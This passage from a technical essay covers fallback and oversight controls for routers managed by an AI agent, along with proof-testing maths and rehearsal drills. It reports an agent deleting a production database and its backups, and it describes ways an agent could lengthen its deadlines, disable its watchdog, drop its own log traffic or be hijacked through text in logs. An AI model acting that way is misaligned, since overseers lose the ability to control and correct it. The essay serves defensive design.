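A smaller operator can rent a mobile or satellite connection from another company, but it needs to find out what that connection depends on. Some telecoms companies used Rogers' mobile network to operate their own networks, so the outage affected them too.

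The backup connection can lead to the router's console port, a socket for a direct serial cable. Commands typed there do not pass through the router's network connections, so the agent's filter on E1 would not block them. A console server connects several of these ports to an outside line, so engineers don't have to travel. If an engineer on duty needed two minutes after the alarm to connect and delete the filter, customers would regain service after 30 + 120 + 60 = 210 seconds. The drawbacks are the equipment at each site, the line rental and another entry point that attackers might use.

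Engineers also need to be able to log in during an outage. Routers often rely on a central server to check passwords, and an outage can make that server unreachable. CISA's *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure* advises operators to use accounts stored on the device only in emergencies, check that each use was authorised, and change the password afterwards. It also recommends keeping the everyday login server separate from the company's main identity system. A sealed paper copy of an emergency password works without a network, but anyone who steals it can use it, so each use of the password should trigger an alarm. Login codes sent by text message won't arrive if the outage has disabled the phones.

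A fallback can also depend on staff communication and physical access. Mauch recommends printed contact lists and a backup conference system that staff have tested. In *Disaster Recovery Process*, Shultz (2021) adds that the physical keys to a room should not be kept behind the electronic lock they are meant to bypass. After its 2025 outages, Cloudflare also planned to remove circular dependencies from its emergency procedures.

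### Copies the agent cannot delete

CISA advises operators to store configurations centrally and send them to devices, because an intruder may have altered the copy on a router. But engineers may be unable to reach the central store during an outage. A second, read-only copy at each site solves this if it contains numerical addresses as well as names. The operator has to update this copy after each confirmed change and encrypt any passwords in it.

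An incident in April 2026 showed why backups need separate permissions. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, said that a coding agent deleted its live database and the backups in one command. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was trying to fix a login problem it had run into while working in a test environment. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* adds that the access token had much broader rights than its intended task required. The backups were on the same storage volume as the database, and the most recent remaining restore point was months old.

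Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, later recovered the data. It also extended the 48-hour recovery period it already offered on its website to deletions requested by software. For a network, the equivalent is to keep configuration backups under an account the agent cannot use, with a delay before anyone can delete them permanently.

### What the agent must not control

The PocketOS agent later wrote that it had broken the rules in its instructions. Limits enforced by separate software avoid this problem, but only if the agent's account cannot change them.

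| The agent must not | Enforcement on the router | Enforcement in the management system |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthen its rollback deadline | Accept commits only from the gateway's account | The gateway sets the deadline and confirms the change |
| Reset its watchdog | Accept resets only from the test probe's account | The probe runs on another host |
| Edit its logs | Send each entry off the router immediately; deny the agent access to logging settings | The log store accepts new entries but no edits or deletions |
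| Change the rules that gate it | Deny the agent access to accounts and permissions | A person other than the author approves each rule change |

Routers commonly support roles that allow some commands and deny others. NETCONF's access-control rules can also restrict particular operations and parts of the configuration. Neither normally checks the values inside an allowed command, so an account with permission to send a confirmed commit can also set the deadline. The gateway therefore has to set the deadline instead.

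The operator also has to prevent the agent from interfering with the fallback indirectly. An agent that is allowed to edit filters could drop the packets that carry its logs, even if it cannot open the log store. It could also redirect the probe's test traffic around the faulty router, or block the time server and let a clock drift until a lease lasts too long. Before each commit, the gateway should check that logs, probes, heartbeats and time signals will still get through.

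These restrictions matter even if nobody has attacked the agent. Suppose E1 keeps reverting a change because customers' traffic fails the test. The agent might conclude that the timer is too short and lengthen it, or that the watchdog is faulty and switch it off. An attacker who has taken over the agent through misleading text in a log might make the same changes on purpose. The gateway can block them whether the agent is mistaken or compromised. A compromised agent is more likely to search for gaps, though, so blocking only the obvious commands is not enough.

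NSA recommends specifying by job title who approves changes to the management network and who carries them out. The drawback is that an urgent correction to the rules needs a second person. An operator can allow one engineer to use an emergency account instead, provided the agent cannot use it and others review the change afterwards.

### How often to test a fallback

A backup link can fail months before anyone needs it. Engineers look for such hidden faults with a proof test, which deliberately uses the fallback to see whether it works.

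Suppose hidden faults appear at a constant rate $\lambda$, and a test every $T$ hours finds and removes them. At time $t$ after a test, the probability that a fault is present is about $\lambda t$, as long as this is small. The average over the whole interval is

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda t\,dt = \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

where PFD stands for probability of failure on demand. With a rate of 0.00001 faults per hour, yearly tests give 0.00001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.044. Monthly tests, every 730 hours, give 0.0037. More frequent testing alone moves this fallback from the SIL 1 range to the SIL 2 range for low demand, although a SIL has other requirements too.

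*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, limits the formula to fallbacks that have to act no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as they are tested. The formula suits E1's emergency console link but not the rollback timer in the earlier example. That timer had to act 20 times a year, so a real bad change would usually reveal a fault before the yearly test did.

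The formula also assumes that the test finds every fault. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls this assumption "overly optimistic" for many applications. Creating a real emergency as a test can be impractical or dangerous. In an illustrative example from HSE, a valve has 0.016 dangerous faults a year and a full test every four years, which gives an average failure probability of 0.032. A partial test every three months can find faults that account for 0.009 of the 0.016 a year, which lowers the average to 0.015. Running the partial test more often cannot lower it below 0.014, because only the full test can find the remaining faults.

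A monthly login to E1's console is also a partial test. It checks the line and the password but not whether the router will accept the saved configuration. If half of the hidden faults appear only when engineers restore that configuration, which they do once a year, the average unavailability is 0.0018 + 0.0219 ≈ 0.024, far above the 0.0037 expected if the monthly test caught every fault.

The formula's most serious omission is design errors. Suppose the console server looks up its login server by a name that only the company's own name servers can resolve. Every monthly test passes because the name servers are working, and the console fails the first time they are down. The fault has been there since installation, so it has no failure rate to put into the formula. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains that the average in IEC 61508 mainly describes hardware. The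 paper models software with a fixed probability of failure on each demand, which repeating the same test doesn't lower. Engineers have to test the fallback under the conditions of a real outage to find the error, then correct the design.

### Rehearsing the three losses

Large internet companies rehearse such conditions on live systems. Google started its disaster-recovery tests in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Facebook began shutting down whole data centres as drills after Hurricane Sandy damaged internet infrastructure in 2012, Data Center Knowledge (2016) reported. During the October 2021 outage, individual data centres were using tens of megawatts less power than usual, and a sudden return to full load could have damaged electrical systems. Engineers used their experience from these "storm" drills to restore traffic gradually, although no drill had simulated the loss of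 the backbone.

Rogers' drills had not exposed the company's dependence on its own phones and core network. Xona Partners recommend going beyond "tabletop" exercises, in which staff only talk through an imagined outage. Staff can learn from such a discussion that nobody knows whom to call, but they will rarely discover an expired password.

For E1, the operator could run these rehearsals:

| Loss | What engineers do | What should happen |
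|---|---|---|
| Agent | Stop it while it is drafting, before confirmation, midway through a plan and when idle; also freeze it without closing its session | The gateway takes the action prescribed for each stage |
| Management link | Make a harmless confirmed commit, then block the link | E1 reverts on time, and an engineer gets in through the console without company phones or name servers |
| Oversight | Freeze the monitoring data and leave an approval request unanswered | The lease expires, E1 refuses new commits and the request counts as refused |

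Once each test passes separately, the operator should combine them, since one fault can cause all three losses. Larger tests can reveal problems that smaller ones miss. *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes how Meta prepared for a sudden power loss across a whole region. Meta's safeguards had already worked for faults within single data centres, but engineers still found vulnerabilities.

Engineers also need practice with the fallback tools. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a faulty configuration change that disrupted services and internal tools worldwide. Some engineers went to secure rooms with backup access to the live systems. The backup tools worked, but Google concluded that its engineers needed to know them better and test them more often. When an agent does most of the routine repairs, engineers use the tools less, which makes it harder to stay familiar with them.

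### When the rehearsal causes an outage

A rehearsal can cause a real outage. In one Google test, engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred to find hidden dependencies. Within minutes, employees and outside users lost access to important systems. The engineers stopped the test and tried to roll back the change, but this failed because they had never tested the rollback. They restored access within an hour by another method. Google now requires engineers to test the rollback before such a large exercise.

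In another case, a routine test of Google's automation sent machines at small sites around the world to be wiped. An empty reply had removed the restriction that limited the wipe command to one site, so the command applied to all of them. Engineers switched off the automation and moved traffic to larger sites within an hour, but rebuilding most of the capacity took three days. Neither case involved an AI agent.

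An operator can include this risk when deciding how often to test. Suppose engineers need the console link $d$ times a year, and a failure of the link then costs $H_f$ full-network minutes. Each test causes an outage with probability $r$, at a cost of $H_r$. With $\lambda$ and $T$ now in years, the average yearly harm is

$$d\,\frac{\lambda T}{2}\,H_f + \frac{r\,H_r}{T}$$

Suppose engineers need the link once every two years and its failure at that point causes 240 minutes of outage, while one test in 200 causes a 10-minute outage. With the same fault rate as before, yearly tests lead to an average of about 5.3 minutes of outage a year, monthly tests to 1.0 and weekly tests to 2.7. Monthly testing is therefore better than weekly here, even though weekly tests find faults sooner.

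The operator can reduce $r$ and $H_r$ by starting on a spare router, then testing E1 at a quiet hour while E2 has room for all the traffic. Before the test, engineers should set a condition for stopping it and check that the stop command does not use the link they are about to block. If E1 carries emergency calls, they should first move those calls to E2 and place test calls to check that emergency calls connect.
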